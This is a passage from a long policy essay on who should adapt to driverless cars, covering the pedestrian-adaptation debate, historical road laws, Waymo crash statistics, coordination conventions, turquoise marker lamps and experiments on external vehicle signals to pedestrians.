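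Brooks's joke contains the good point that asking people to behave costs little but often doesn't work. Anyone who proposes that pedestrians adapt therefore has to estimate what they will do after the campaign. In the example above, this would be like assuming a failure rate of 60% for the training instead of 10%.

Ng's fuller argument, in an article carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was that people have always changed their behaviour for new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand on railway tracks, and drivers learned to be careful around school buses because small children may dart out. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in the same article that Ng was moving the goalposts, and that if driverless cars were safe only when separated from everybody else, the world already had trains.

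The railway comparison supports Ng up to a point. A train can't swerve and needs a long distance to stop, so the person on the track can plainly avoid a collision more easily. But a car in a city can usually stop, and it shares the street with people who have to cross it. The school bus example supports him less. Drivers slow down around school buses because their own cars endanger children, which is closer to how driverless cars should behave under the first view.

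The Arizona death also shows the limits of asking people to obey the law. The woman was crossing where she shouldn't have been, but America's National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system had made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. People cross in such places every day. One company could have prepared its software for this far more easily than a government could have stopped it.

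The two men disagreed less than it seems. Taken narrowly, Ng asked for nothing new, since a person on a pogo stick shouldn't be in the middle of a highway whoever is driving, and the first view allows that. Brooks told one of his readers that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, but that it would take decades. He was objecting largely to an industry that had promised cars would very soon fit into existing streets and now wanted the streets to change. Uber and Waymo both disowned Ng's idea at the time, telling reporters they wanted cars that could handle the world as it was.

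### Red flags and jaywalkers

Both sides also cite older history. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the "red flag law", put nearly the whole burden of adapting on the newcomer. A steam-powered road vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878, and in 1896 it dropped the rule that someone had to walk in front of light motor vehicles.

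People who want third parties to adapt treat the law as a warning, because a car that has to keep pace with a pedestrian is of little use. But the rule may have been sensible when it began. In 1865 road engines were rare and heavy, horses were everywhere, and a frightened horse could kill someone. Sending one man ahead with a flag was probably easier than retraining the horses. Thirty years later the vehicles were lighter and easier to control, and it made more sense to get horses used to them. Such rules tend to stay in force after the facts that justified them have changed. That is just as true of a rule that makes firefighters learn to move cars that may, in a few years, move by themselves.

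The historian Peter Norton tells the opposite story in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), his book on how cars took over American streets. In the early twentieth century, people walked across city streets wherever they liked and children played in them. When a car killed somebody, newspapers and judges tended to blame the driver. In 1923, more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device on every car limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the measure and defeated it.

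Norton describes how these groups then worked to change who got the blame. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to cross a city street. Campaigners ridiculed jaywalkers in public, safety lessons taught children to stay out of the road, and cities, notably Los Angeles in 1925, passed ordinances restricting where pedestrians could cross. As a result, much of the duty of care moved from drivers to pedestrians.

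Supporters of the second view can rightly reply that crossing at the corner takes a few seconds and saves lives, and that hardly anyone would now want children playing in traffic. But changes in pedestrians' behavior didn't make the roads safe. As cars multiplied, American road deaths rose to an average of more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s, and the public came to accept them in exchange for mobility, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Deaths then fell until the end of the century, even though people drove more, because of better technology and pressure from safety campaigners. Once pedestrians had taken on part of the responsibility for safety, carmakers may have felt less pressure to improve their cars.

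Norton's history also counts against letting whoever is best organised choose who should adapt. The motor clubs had money and a single aim, while pedestrians included everyone and so did not form a distinct group. A campaign can persuade a city that pedestrians are the cheapest cost avoiders even if nobody has worked out the costs.

### What the crash record supports

The most attractive argument for asking third parties to adjust is that they benefit. If driverless cars injure fewer people, a pedestrian who has to learn what a light on the car means, or wait a little longer at the kerb, gets a safer street in return. This partly meets Hansson's demand that a new risk benefit the people exposed to it.

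By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the human rate. That 93% reduction is almost the same as the 92% Waymo reported earlier, after 56.7 million miles.

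Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the places where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the rate for its cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

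*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry's road safety institute, IIHS, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that caused injury. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

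But neither comparison covers freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo doesn't yet give a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable one. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so if a driver swerved around a stopped taxi and hit a cyclist, the crash wouldn't appear. The human average is an easier standard to meet than the careful and competent driver in British law. The record also covers only Waymo. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's rivals because they don't publish their mileage.

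Empty taxis are another complication, since there are fewer people to injure when they crash. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82%. This is a good answer, and empty taxis can't explain why fewer pedestrians got hurt. But Waymo goes too far when it announces that at least 841 people avoided injury. Waymo explains in a note that 841 is its estimate of the number of crashes prevented, assuming at least one person would have been injured in each.

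Injury rates don't include delays, however frequent or long. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, some drivers sat behind Waymo cars for more than three hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. Several of the cars ran out of battery in the jam, and tow trucks couldn't reach them. In a power cut the previous December, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars froze for at least two minutes.

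Waymo's safety record is strong evidence for letting these cars onto the road, but weaker evidence that pedestrians should adapt to them. Waymo achieved it among untrained people, so the gain evidently doesn't depend on their learning anything new. The cars' benefits are a better reason to ask emergency crews to adapt. If driverless cars prevent injuries now but still get in the way of fire engines, holding them back until they can read every gesture would lead to avoidable deaths. Two hours of training may be a small thing to ask to avoid that delay, especially if the company pays for it.

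### Small burdens on many people

Critics can object that the cost comparison favours the company, though it looks impartial. The $20 million for software appears on an invoice, but nobody bills for the three seconds a man spends on the kerb wondering what a turquoise light means, or for the four minutes a salon assistant spends on the phone. American law makes companies report crashes, but a pedestrian's hesitation leaves no record. Analysts who add up only what is on record will tend to put the public's burden at zero.

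One way to weigh these small burdens is to add up the delays. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a robotaxi delays the people around it by one second more per mile than a human driver would have. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 75,000 hours, or about 90 hours of waiting for each of the 841 injury crashes the company estimates it prevented. At ten seconds a mile, it would be about 900 hours per crash, and some people would start to doubt that the trade was worthwhile. Small burdens can be large in total and still be worth bearing, but somebody has to measure them to find out. Regulators could start by requiring companies to report long stops as well as crashes.

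Some philosophers would refuse to add up seconds of delay across many people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. By that reasoning, no number of brief waits at the kerb could outweigh a pedestrian's broken spine, which helps the case for driverless cars. But it also means a robotaxi company can't justify delaying a fire engine by pointing to the thousands of passengers who got home a little sooner.

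## The view that both sides should meet at a shared standard

Some encounters go badly even though both sides give way. A pedestrian waits for a driverless car, the car waits for the pedestrian, and after a few seconds they both set off at once. More waiting by either side wouldn't help, because they have no rule that both can be relied on to follow. According to the third view, companies should build their machines to a shared standard and everyone else should learn it once.

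### Lewis on conventions

The American philosopher David Lewis explained how such rules work in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one good way and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back, though a rule that the other person rang back would have worked too.

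For Lewis, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if people in a group follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be another pattern that would have worked if people had settled on it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Nobody has to agree to the convention or enforce it. It can grow out of precedent, or out of one option standing out from the rest.

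Suppose a pedestrian and a driverless car reach a crossing where there is no rule for who goes first. In this table of invented numbers, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the pedestrian, and the second is its value to the car's passengers.

| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −100, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable. If the pedestrian crosses while the car waits, he would drop from 2 to 0 by stopping, and the passengers would drop from 1 to −10 if the car drove on. The same is true in reverse if the car goes first. So "pedestrians first" and "cars first" could each become a convention.

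With no convention, each side has to guess. With these numbers, the only pair of odds at which neither side could do better by guessing differently has the pedestrian going 15% of the time and the car 2%. Both then wait in 83% of encounters and both go in 0.3%, so one side goes while the other waits in only about one encounter in six. On average, an encounter is worth 0.02 to the pedestrian and 0.15 to the passengers. Under either convention, the side that waits gets 1, far more than either side gets without one.

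Adjustment by one side alone doesn't solve this, because a car's waiting only helps once pedestrians expect it. If a company makes its cars wait every time but pedestrians don't know it, cautious pedestrians will wait too, and everybody gets 0.

But a convention's stability is no evidence that it shares the burden fairly. In Oberlin, the caller did all the redialling. Peter Norton's history of American streets describes something close to a switch from "pedestrians first" to "cars first", and the second rule has lasted a century. Even a rule that gave passengers 2.9 and pedestrians 0.1 would hold, because a pedestrian who ignored it would do worse.

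### Five procedures or one

Shared standards also reduce how much people have to learn. Suppose 10,000 emergency responders work in places where five robotaxi fleets operate, and each fleet has its own way of unlocking a car, switching it to manual control and reaching its remote staff. The responders would need 50,000 trainings in all, compared with 10,000 if the fleets shared one procedure. A sixth fleet would add another 10,000 unless it used the common procedure. At two hours per training and $60 an hour, the common procedure would cut the annual cost for five fleets from $6 million to $1.2 million.

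The real saving would probably be smaller, since some of what crews learn applies to every fleet. If half of each course were the same, a responder who had taken one would need only half of each of the other four, and the total would equal 30,000 full trainings. But this calculation doesn't count mix-ups, and someone who has learned five procedures can remember one perfectly and use it on the wrong car.

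A common procedure also affects who should adapt. In the earlier cost example, training firefighters was cheaper than changing the software for up to about 167 cities, but only because one course covered all five companies' cars. If each fleet needed its own course, that limit would fall to about 33 cities. Standardising therefore makes it more reasonable to ask firefighters to adapt, but it also gives companies a better excuse not to change their software.

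The same logic applies to other third parties. Website owners can use one robots.txt file to give instructions to all automated visitors because the format is shared. Pedestrians might learn one new signal without training, by seeing it every day, but they are unlikely to learn a different one for each make of car.

### Turquoise lamps

The new vehicle signal closest to becoming an international standard is a lamp that shows a car is driving itself. Nevada officials were already debating one in 2011. *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, reports that the state's head of motor vehicles, Bruce Breslow, called it the "Bresbulb". The colour now favoured is turquoise, also called cyan or blue-green. It appears in J3134, a recommended practice that carmakers are free to ignore. SAE International, a society of engineers, issued J3134 in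 May 2019 and revised it in December 2025 (*Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, 2025).

In principle, almost any colour would work if everyone used it. Electrek (2023) reported that Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise because it is easy to see and no traffic light, emergency light or existing car light uses it. People with colour-deficient vision can also make it out. The lamps were meant partly for the police. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching the road, while at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car needs them to take over. An officer who sees a driver watching a film needs to know which level the car is operating at. Mercedes-Benz got special permission for its lamps and has said it wants turquoise to become the standard colour for cars at Level 3 and above.

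In China, the lamps spread by imitation. Li Auto began using them in 2022, and most Chinese brands followed, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026). But companies also put them on Level 2 cars, whose drivers still had to watch the road. Smith saw such cars in Chinese showrooms and warned that the practice would ruin the signal. If both kinds of car use the lamps, a police officer who sees someone asleep inside can't tell from the lamps whether that person should be driving.

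In July 2026, after hundreds of thousands of these cars had reached the road, China's regulators told carmakers to stop fitting the lamps, which had never complied with the national lighting standard. In October they proposed a new standard that would allow turquoise lamps only on cars with systems at Level 3 or above and require the lamps to switch on and off automatically, according to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026). In the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) article *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺* (2026), the engineer Hu Chuan said that such lamps may be needed once cars drive themselves, but only with one standard, one meaning and one set of uses.

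The United States took a similar step in the same month. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that NHTSA proposed four to eight steady cyan lamps per vehicle. O'Neill (2026) explains in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* that this would be an "if equipped" standard, so companies could leave the lamps off but would have to follow the rules if they fitted them.

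The United Nations has moved more slowly. In October 2025, Japan's expert urged the UN's vehicle lighting group to have a rule on the lamps ready by mid-2026, in time for the new regulations on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN forum approved those regulations in June, but the lamp rule was still a draft in September. UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026), a July paper for the UN's regional commission for Europe, lists open questions for governments, including whether the rule should cover tractors and whether the lamps should work on parked vehicles. Technical specifications drafted in June would have made front and rear lamps compulsory, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September draft from an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, covers only vehicles whose makers choose to fit them. A tentative line in the September draft would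 also let countries ban the lamps.

| Draft | Stage | Are lamps compulsory? | When they light up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed in October 2026 | No | When nobody has to watch the road |
| China | Open for comment until 19 December 2026, with a planned start on 1 January 2028 | No, and Level 2 cars may not have them | While a system at Level 3 or above is driving |
| United Nations | Still a draft in September 2026 | Not in the September draft | In fully automated mode, under the June specifications |

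Because the lamps would be optional, people could learn very little from not seeing one. If 60 of every 100 cars were driverless and half of those had lamps, 30 of the 70 cars without a turquoise light would have no driver. A pedestrian who had learned the convention might still look for a face in one of those 30 and lose a few seconds, as he does now.

Under the American draft, the turquoise light that puzzled the man on the kerb would mean only that nobody in the car had to watch the road. Even if he had learned this, he wouldn't know whether the car had detected him or was about to stop.

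### Light bands, text, symbols and sounds

Designers have proposed many other signals to fill that gap. In *Taming the eHMI jungle*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) compared 70 concepts on 18 features, such as colour, position and whether the signal would still work with several people around. They noted that researchers disagreed about which type of signal to use and what kind of message it should send. Most of the concepts dealt with one pedestrian crossing in front of one car, which is the easiest case. On a busy street, a message meant for one person may also reach many others.

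A light band is a strip of light whose colour, length or movement changes. In one design, the band grows longer when the car gives way and shrinks when it sets off, which people could follow after brief training. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) recount in *Survey on eHMI concepts* that another design used steady green for a waiting car and fast-moving red for a moving one, but people took the colours to mean the opposite. The mistake is easy to understand, because green on a car could just as well mean that the car is going as that the person looking at it may go, which is what it means on a traffic light.

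Text avoids that puzzle for people who can read it. Designs range from "OK" to a 51-character message saying that the car is slowing down and the street is safe to cross. But text has to be large and short, and it is useless to small children and many foreign visitors. Symbols, such as a raised hand, a smile or a zebra crossing projected onto the road, don't require a shared language but can be ambiguous. A smile might mean that the car has detected you, that it will stop, or only that its makers wanted it to look friendly.

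Sound is the only one of these signals that can reach blind pedestrians. It also has a precedent, because the United States and the European Union already require electric cars to make a noise at low speed. People don't have to learn anything new, since the noise tells them a car is near, as engine noise always has. But thirty cars speaking aloud at a busy junction would be unbearable, so sound is a poor way to send detailed messages.

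Companies were just as divided as researchers. Of the 22 industry concepts that Bazilinskyy and colleagues collected, 4 used text, 11 used lights or symbols, and 7 used both. A distinctive light helps sell cars, so brands have a reason to differ, even though a convention works best when they all use the same signal.

### Whether a car may tell a pedestrian what to do

Designers disagree most sharply over whether a car should describe its own behaviour ("Stopping") or instruct the pedestrian ("Walk"). Eleven of the 22 industry concepts addressed the pedestrian, six described the car and four did both. Volvo recommended against telling other people what to do next, because it might confuse them, and the anthropologist Melissa Cefkin agreed. Ackermann and colleagues favoured instructions, arguing that pedestrians prefer them.

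Instructions seem to be more persuasive. *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2022) describes an online test in which 908 people were surer whether to cross when a message addressed the pedestrian than when it was about the car. The researchers warned, however, that a persuasive message such as "Cross please" could be dangerous if the pedestrian didn't check the road himself.

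I think the warning is decisive for a moving car in ordinary traffic.

 

The message "Safe to cross" makes a claim about the whole road, including a motorcycle that may be overtaking on the far side, while "Stopping" describes something the car's own software controls. If the motorcycle hits the pedestrian, he can say that he was following the car's instruction, which is why Bazilinskyy and colleagues list liability among the obstacles to written instructions. Human drivers make the same mistake when they wave people across, but a fleet that repeated it in every city would be much more dangerous.

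Regulators are mostly keeping out of this dispute by allowing signals, such as a steady cyan lamp, that can't express an instruction like "walk". The Chinese draft would also ban light patterns that form expressive faces, and text on vehicle lamps other than illuminated logos.

### Who chooses the convention

Lewis's account explains why it matters who picks the standard. Once a convention is established, nobody gains by abandoning it alone, so whoever chooses between "pedestrians first" and "cars first" may be choosing for decades. Companies and their suppliers are well placed to influence that choice. Lighting experts drafted the UN rule, and the carmakers' association OICA sought exceptions to a separate UN proposal to ban any vehicle light that the rules don't list, according to Driving Vision News (2025). Japan presented a survey of drivers in four countries as evidence on whether the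 lamps were needed (UNECE, *ADS vehicle marker lamps*, 2025). Although drivers are sometimes pedestrians too, a person driving behind a robotaxi wants different information from a person about to step in front of it.

Supporters of standards can answer that governments also take part in these meetings. In October 2025, the UN group's chair and the experts from France and Japan backed lamps visible from every side, so that pedestrians as well as police could see them. Representatives of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, raised concerns about other lighting proposals in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They can add that without a committee, the choice would pass to whichever company sold the most cars, as nearly happened with turquoise in China, rather than to pedestrians. These are good reasons to have a committee, but not to keep its present membership. Fire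 services and pedestrian groups could have seats, with their expenses paid.

### People who never learn it

A convention can leave people who don't know it worse off than before. Suppose 90 pedestrians in 100 know that a pulsing light band means the car will give way. A developer might then let its cars brake later, since the light already signals the stop. The 90 can cross sooner, but the other 10 see a car still coming at them. Those 10 are likely to include small children, tourists and people who can't see the light.

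The obvious remedy is for the car to slow early enough that anyone can understand what it is doing, with the signal light only confirming it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that even a single standard signal should make sense without training, because people who have learned a signal tend to fall back on old habits under stress.

This remedy protects people, but it weakens the case for asking pedestrians to learn anything. If a car must already be safe and understandable without its light, the light can save them a second or two at most. A standard is much easier to justify where people have to do something that even good driving can't make obvious, such as switching a stalled taxi to manual control. Firefighters can practise that on paid time, and the 50,000 trainings show what they lose when every company has a different procedure.

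### Marked cars as easy targets

Marking a car as a machine may also invite people to take advantage of it. 上海证券报 reported that, according to China's automotive standards institute, other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars with the turquoise lamps and to tailgate them. The report included no figures, and the cars still had human drivers, so this is weak evidence about driverless ones. But the crossing table shows why it could happen. Anyone who knows that a car will always wait gets 2 by going first, and on a busy street the car might hardly move.

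A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car at a crossing where pedestrians have priority is using a right that human drivers often ignore, not exploiting the car. Cutting in and tailgating, however, endanger people, and no rule permits them. Hiding that a car is automated would help only a little, since most robotaxis are recognisable from their roof sensors. It would do more for private cars that look like any other, but those are the cars whose status the police most need to know. Emergency crews could also benefit from knowing it, and UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September proposal, lists smooth passage for emergency vehicles among the lamps' purposes. Police can treat drivers who cut in like any other dangerous driver, and an automated car will usually have recorded the incident on camera.

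## Do pedestrians understand automated vehicles without being taught?

A driver's face probably matters less to pedestrians than the man on the kerb assumed when he looked for one. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey and Terken, 2017) used video of busy traffic to study how pedestrians and drivers settled who would go first. It found that deliberate signals such as gestures were rare or absent, and that eye contact played no major role and mattered less than how the vehicles moved.

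People describe their own habits a little differently. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians' Perspective*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022) asked 85 people what they considered before crossing. 86% chose the vehicle's speed, but 66% also wanted something explicit, such as a gesture or a word from the driver. Perhaps people like the reassurance of a nod even though they usually cross without one.

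A car's movement is hard to fake, because a car that has slowed to walking pace is less dangerous whatever its lights show. Where the car stops can also help. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), people are more likely to think a vehicle is giving way, and to start crossing, when it stops farther back from the crosswalk. A driverless car can do the same without pedestrians having to learn anything new.

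But a car's movement is an imperfect signal. People are bad at noticing changes in speed when a car is far away, and a car may be slowing down for somebody else.

### Familiar headlights and an unfamiliar light band

*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) recreated the second problem on a virtual street. Thirty people aged 20 to 36, wearing headsets, stood beside a one-lane road with cars queuing at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right at 30 miles an hour, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between the two if they felt comfortable.

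The second car always began to slow as the first one passed. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian, and in the other six it drove on to join the queue. In one block of 30 trials it showed no light. In a second block it flashed its headlights as it slowed, and in a third it pulsed a cyan band around its windscreen. The lights came on whether or not the car was going to stop, and nobody explained what they meant.

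The most informative crossings are those that people began when the car was 6 to 39 metres away. At that distance, the car was too close to leave an easy gap but had not yet slowed to a near stop. The table shows the share of trials in which people began crossing in this range.

| Signal | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car joining the queue | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 2 |
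| Pulsing band | 21% | 7% | 1 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

Even without a light, people crossed about twice as often when the car was stopping for them as when it was joining the queue, so they could partly tell its purpose from its movement. The new band made no significant difference. The headlights made people more willing to cross in both situations, including when the car wasn't going to stop. In trials where the car was joining the queue, it hit the pedestrian about one time in 16 with flashing headlights, compared with one in 87 with no light.

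The collision figures depend on very few people. Five participants accounted for all 14 collisions, and Lee and colleagues had already excluded another whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials. Participants also learned to rely less on the flash, and nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened in the first two misleading trials of a block. They could learn this safely in a headset, but on a street a pedestrian could be seriously injured while learning it.

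This complicates the view that AI should use signals people already know. People acted on the flash even when it was misleading, because it was familiar and needed no teaching. A car should therefore recognize the flash, but this is another reason for it not to use one.

### When people trust the light too much

Explaining a new light doesn't remove this danger and may create it. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) told 60 people aged 18 to 35 what a white light band on a car meant. The participants then walked in a simulator that projected a street around them. A car came round a corner at 30 miles an hour and sometimes gave way. The first 18 times the band lit up, the car stopped for them. The next time, it drove on at full speed.

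Of the 53 people analysed, 35% walked onto the road. Some were more than a metre into it when the car came through, so it hit them. The analysis excluded the other seven volunteers because they had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that showed no sign of yielding, so the remaining group was, if anything, unusually careful. Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after the failure and then recovered almost at once.

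A light that signals a car is giving way can mislead a pedestrian even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that the car might be giving way to a different pedestrian, or to something farther along the road.

*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online study of how a light signalling that a vehicle will yield affects people's willingness to cross. After a tutorial on the light, 149 participants watched videos of a car or a bus approaching in a space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. Each video stopped when the vehicle was 11 metres away, and participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. For a car that kept driving at 30 kilometres an hour, a false yielding light raised the average rating from 1.89 to 3.55. For a bus, the average rose from 1.66 to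 3.54.

A car that was slowing down but had no light scored 3.96, so the false light made a car driving toward people almost as inviting as one braking for them.

These ratings came from people sitting at computers, who may follow a false signal more readily than pedestrians facing a real car. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier study with a real vehicle in which pedestrians relied mainly on its movement when the light and the movement conflicted. Most displays will also be right most of the time. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) reviewed the research in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* and found that participants clearly benefited from a display in the great majority of studies.

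### How much there is to learn

Pedestrians who have never seen a display seem to need between three and a dozen encounters to learn what it means. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) tested the cyan band and the flashing headlights on 40 people, who each had 144 chances to cross in a simulator. People who saw the headlights flash set off about a second earlier than they did without a signal. The band had no effect until people had completed at least one block of 12 trials with it, and then it saved them only about 0.2 seconds.

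Pedestrians learned a different design faster. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes a cyan strip at the foot of the windscreen. As the car gives way, a brighter segment slides towards the pedestrian's side, which is meant to show whom the car has detected. Thirty people aged 20 to 60 tried it in virtual reality, pressing a button when they felt safe to cross. Half first watched an explanatory video of about three minutes.

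People who had seen the video decided 1.35 seconds sooner with the strip than without it, compared with 0.48 seconds sooner for those who hadn't seen the video. The trained group also felt safer with the strip from the first trial, while the untrained group felt safer only from the third. By the last trials, the untrained group's gain in perceived safety had caught up with the trained group's.

The video therefore saved 0.87 seconds per crossing, compared with letting people work the strip out for themselves. Someone would have to cross in front of about 207 such cars to make up the three minutes spent watching it. If most of the advantage disappears after a few crossings, as it did for feelings of safety, they would never make up that time. A city of a million people would spend 50,000 hours watching the video, which is little time per person, but the benefit is small too. The estimate is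 rough because each group had only 15 people.

A stronger argument for teaching comes from an experiment with a real car. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction*, Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) recruited 32 people aged 23 to 68 to cross a lane in an underground car park in Japan. Mirror film hid the real driver. In some trials, a second person pretended to drive and waved the pedestrian across. In others, the driver's seat looked empty, so the car seemed to drive itself. In some of these driverless trials, a display read "not moving" in Japanese once the car had stopped. The researchers then explained the display to the participants and repeated the test.

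After each crossing, people rated whether the car's intention had been easy to understand.

| What the pedestrian met | Strongly agreed | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent driver who waved | 59% | 88% |
| Empty seat, no display | 23% | 65% |
| Empty seat, display | 54% | 86% |
| Empty seat, display, after instruction | 66% | 95% |

People found the car easy to understand in about two thirds of trials even when it had no driver and no display. Adding a display raised that share almost to the level reached with a waving driver, even before anyone had explained the display. Explaining it raised the share a little more.

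However, practice may explain part of the gain from instruction. *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that everyone met the four situations in the same order and had already crossed in front of the car 15 times before the instruction. Trust and hesitation did not change significantly after the instruction. The car also averaged only about 4 kilometres an hour and always stopped, so the result applies better to car parks than to roads where cars travel at 30 miles an hour.

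The experiments suggest that most sighted adults can understand a driverless car well enough from its movement, and that a clear display makes them quicker and more comfortable. I would not ask everyone in a city to take lessons for that benefit. If a company wants to explain its lights, it would be most useful to teach people that a lit band may be meant for somebody else.

### The people missing from the experiments

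The average participant in the two studies of misleading lights was about 25 years old, and the researchers recruited partly through a student union. People that age usually see well, walk fast and are used to new technology, so the results probably understate how much others have to learn.

Guo and colleagues studied people ranging in age from nine to their sixties or older. Those over 60 rated text displays more highly than younger adults did, and so did people who knew very little about traffic rules. If a city chose a plain coloured light because it works in every language, older people could therefore find it harder to understand than text, though text wouldn't help children who can't read yet.

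This research includes almost no blind people. All of Guo's participants had normal or corrected vision. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), which includes a street-crossing experiment with 20 people and a real automated vehicle in Japan, states that the study was "not viable for people with vision impairment". A blind pedestrian can't see a light band or the car slowing down. If an electric car stops quietly, she may not know whether it is waiting for her or whether a car is there at all. A human driver can open the window and call to her.

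Blind people therefore probably bear the largest burden, although these experiments can't measure it. Averages taken from students wouldn't show that burden, even if the display saved everyone else a second.

Many laboratory studies also test just one pedestrian and one approaching vehicle, as Wintersberger, Dey and Löcken (2023) note in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users*. Researchers are starting to try harder scenes, such as the virtual multi-lane streets in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026). But participants still watch the car because the experiment is about it, whereas someone on a real street may be looking for a bus or talking to a friend. Even in the laboratory, some people in pilot tests for the light-band study failed to notice the original light, so the researchers made it brighter.

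Laboratory studies can't measure rare accidents either. If 30 people each crossed 90 times without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 900 crossings, which would be catastrophic in a city where people cross millions of times a day. Waymo's crash record is much better evidence that untrained people can stay safe around these cars, but it doesn't show how long they waited at the kerb before crossing.

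### Pedestrians who take advantage

Once pedestrians learn that an automated car will always stop for them, they can exploit this. Adam Millard-Ball, an American planning researcher, built a model on this idea in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018).

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars now, even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball argues that a law-abiding automated car removes that fear. Pedestrians know it will stop for them, so they can step out whenever it has room to brake.

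The change could be sharp, as the invented numbers used earlier for a crossing without a rule show. Crossing first was worth 2 to the pedestrian, letting the car go first was worth 1, and a collision was worth −100. If *q* is the chance that the car keeps going, stepping out is worth 2 − 102*q* on average and waiting is worth *q*, so he does better to step out when *q* is below 2/103, or about 2%. He would therefore wait if human drivers failed to stop 5% of the time, but he and the pedestrians behind him would step out if automated cars failed to stop 0.1% of the time.

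Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan in 2050, where pedestrians cross at will and hold up cars, and children play basketball in residential streets. He sees two ways for cities to respond. They could put up fences, remove crosswalks and punish jaywalkers more often, which would repeat part of the twentieth-century campaign to clear people off the road. Or they could give more streets to pedestrians and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of busy districts.

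The model applies only if pedestrians know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* explains that while automated and human-driven cars share the streets, people may wait because they can't tell which is which. Marker lamps would remove some of that doubt.

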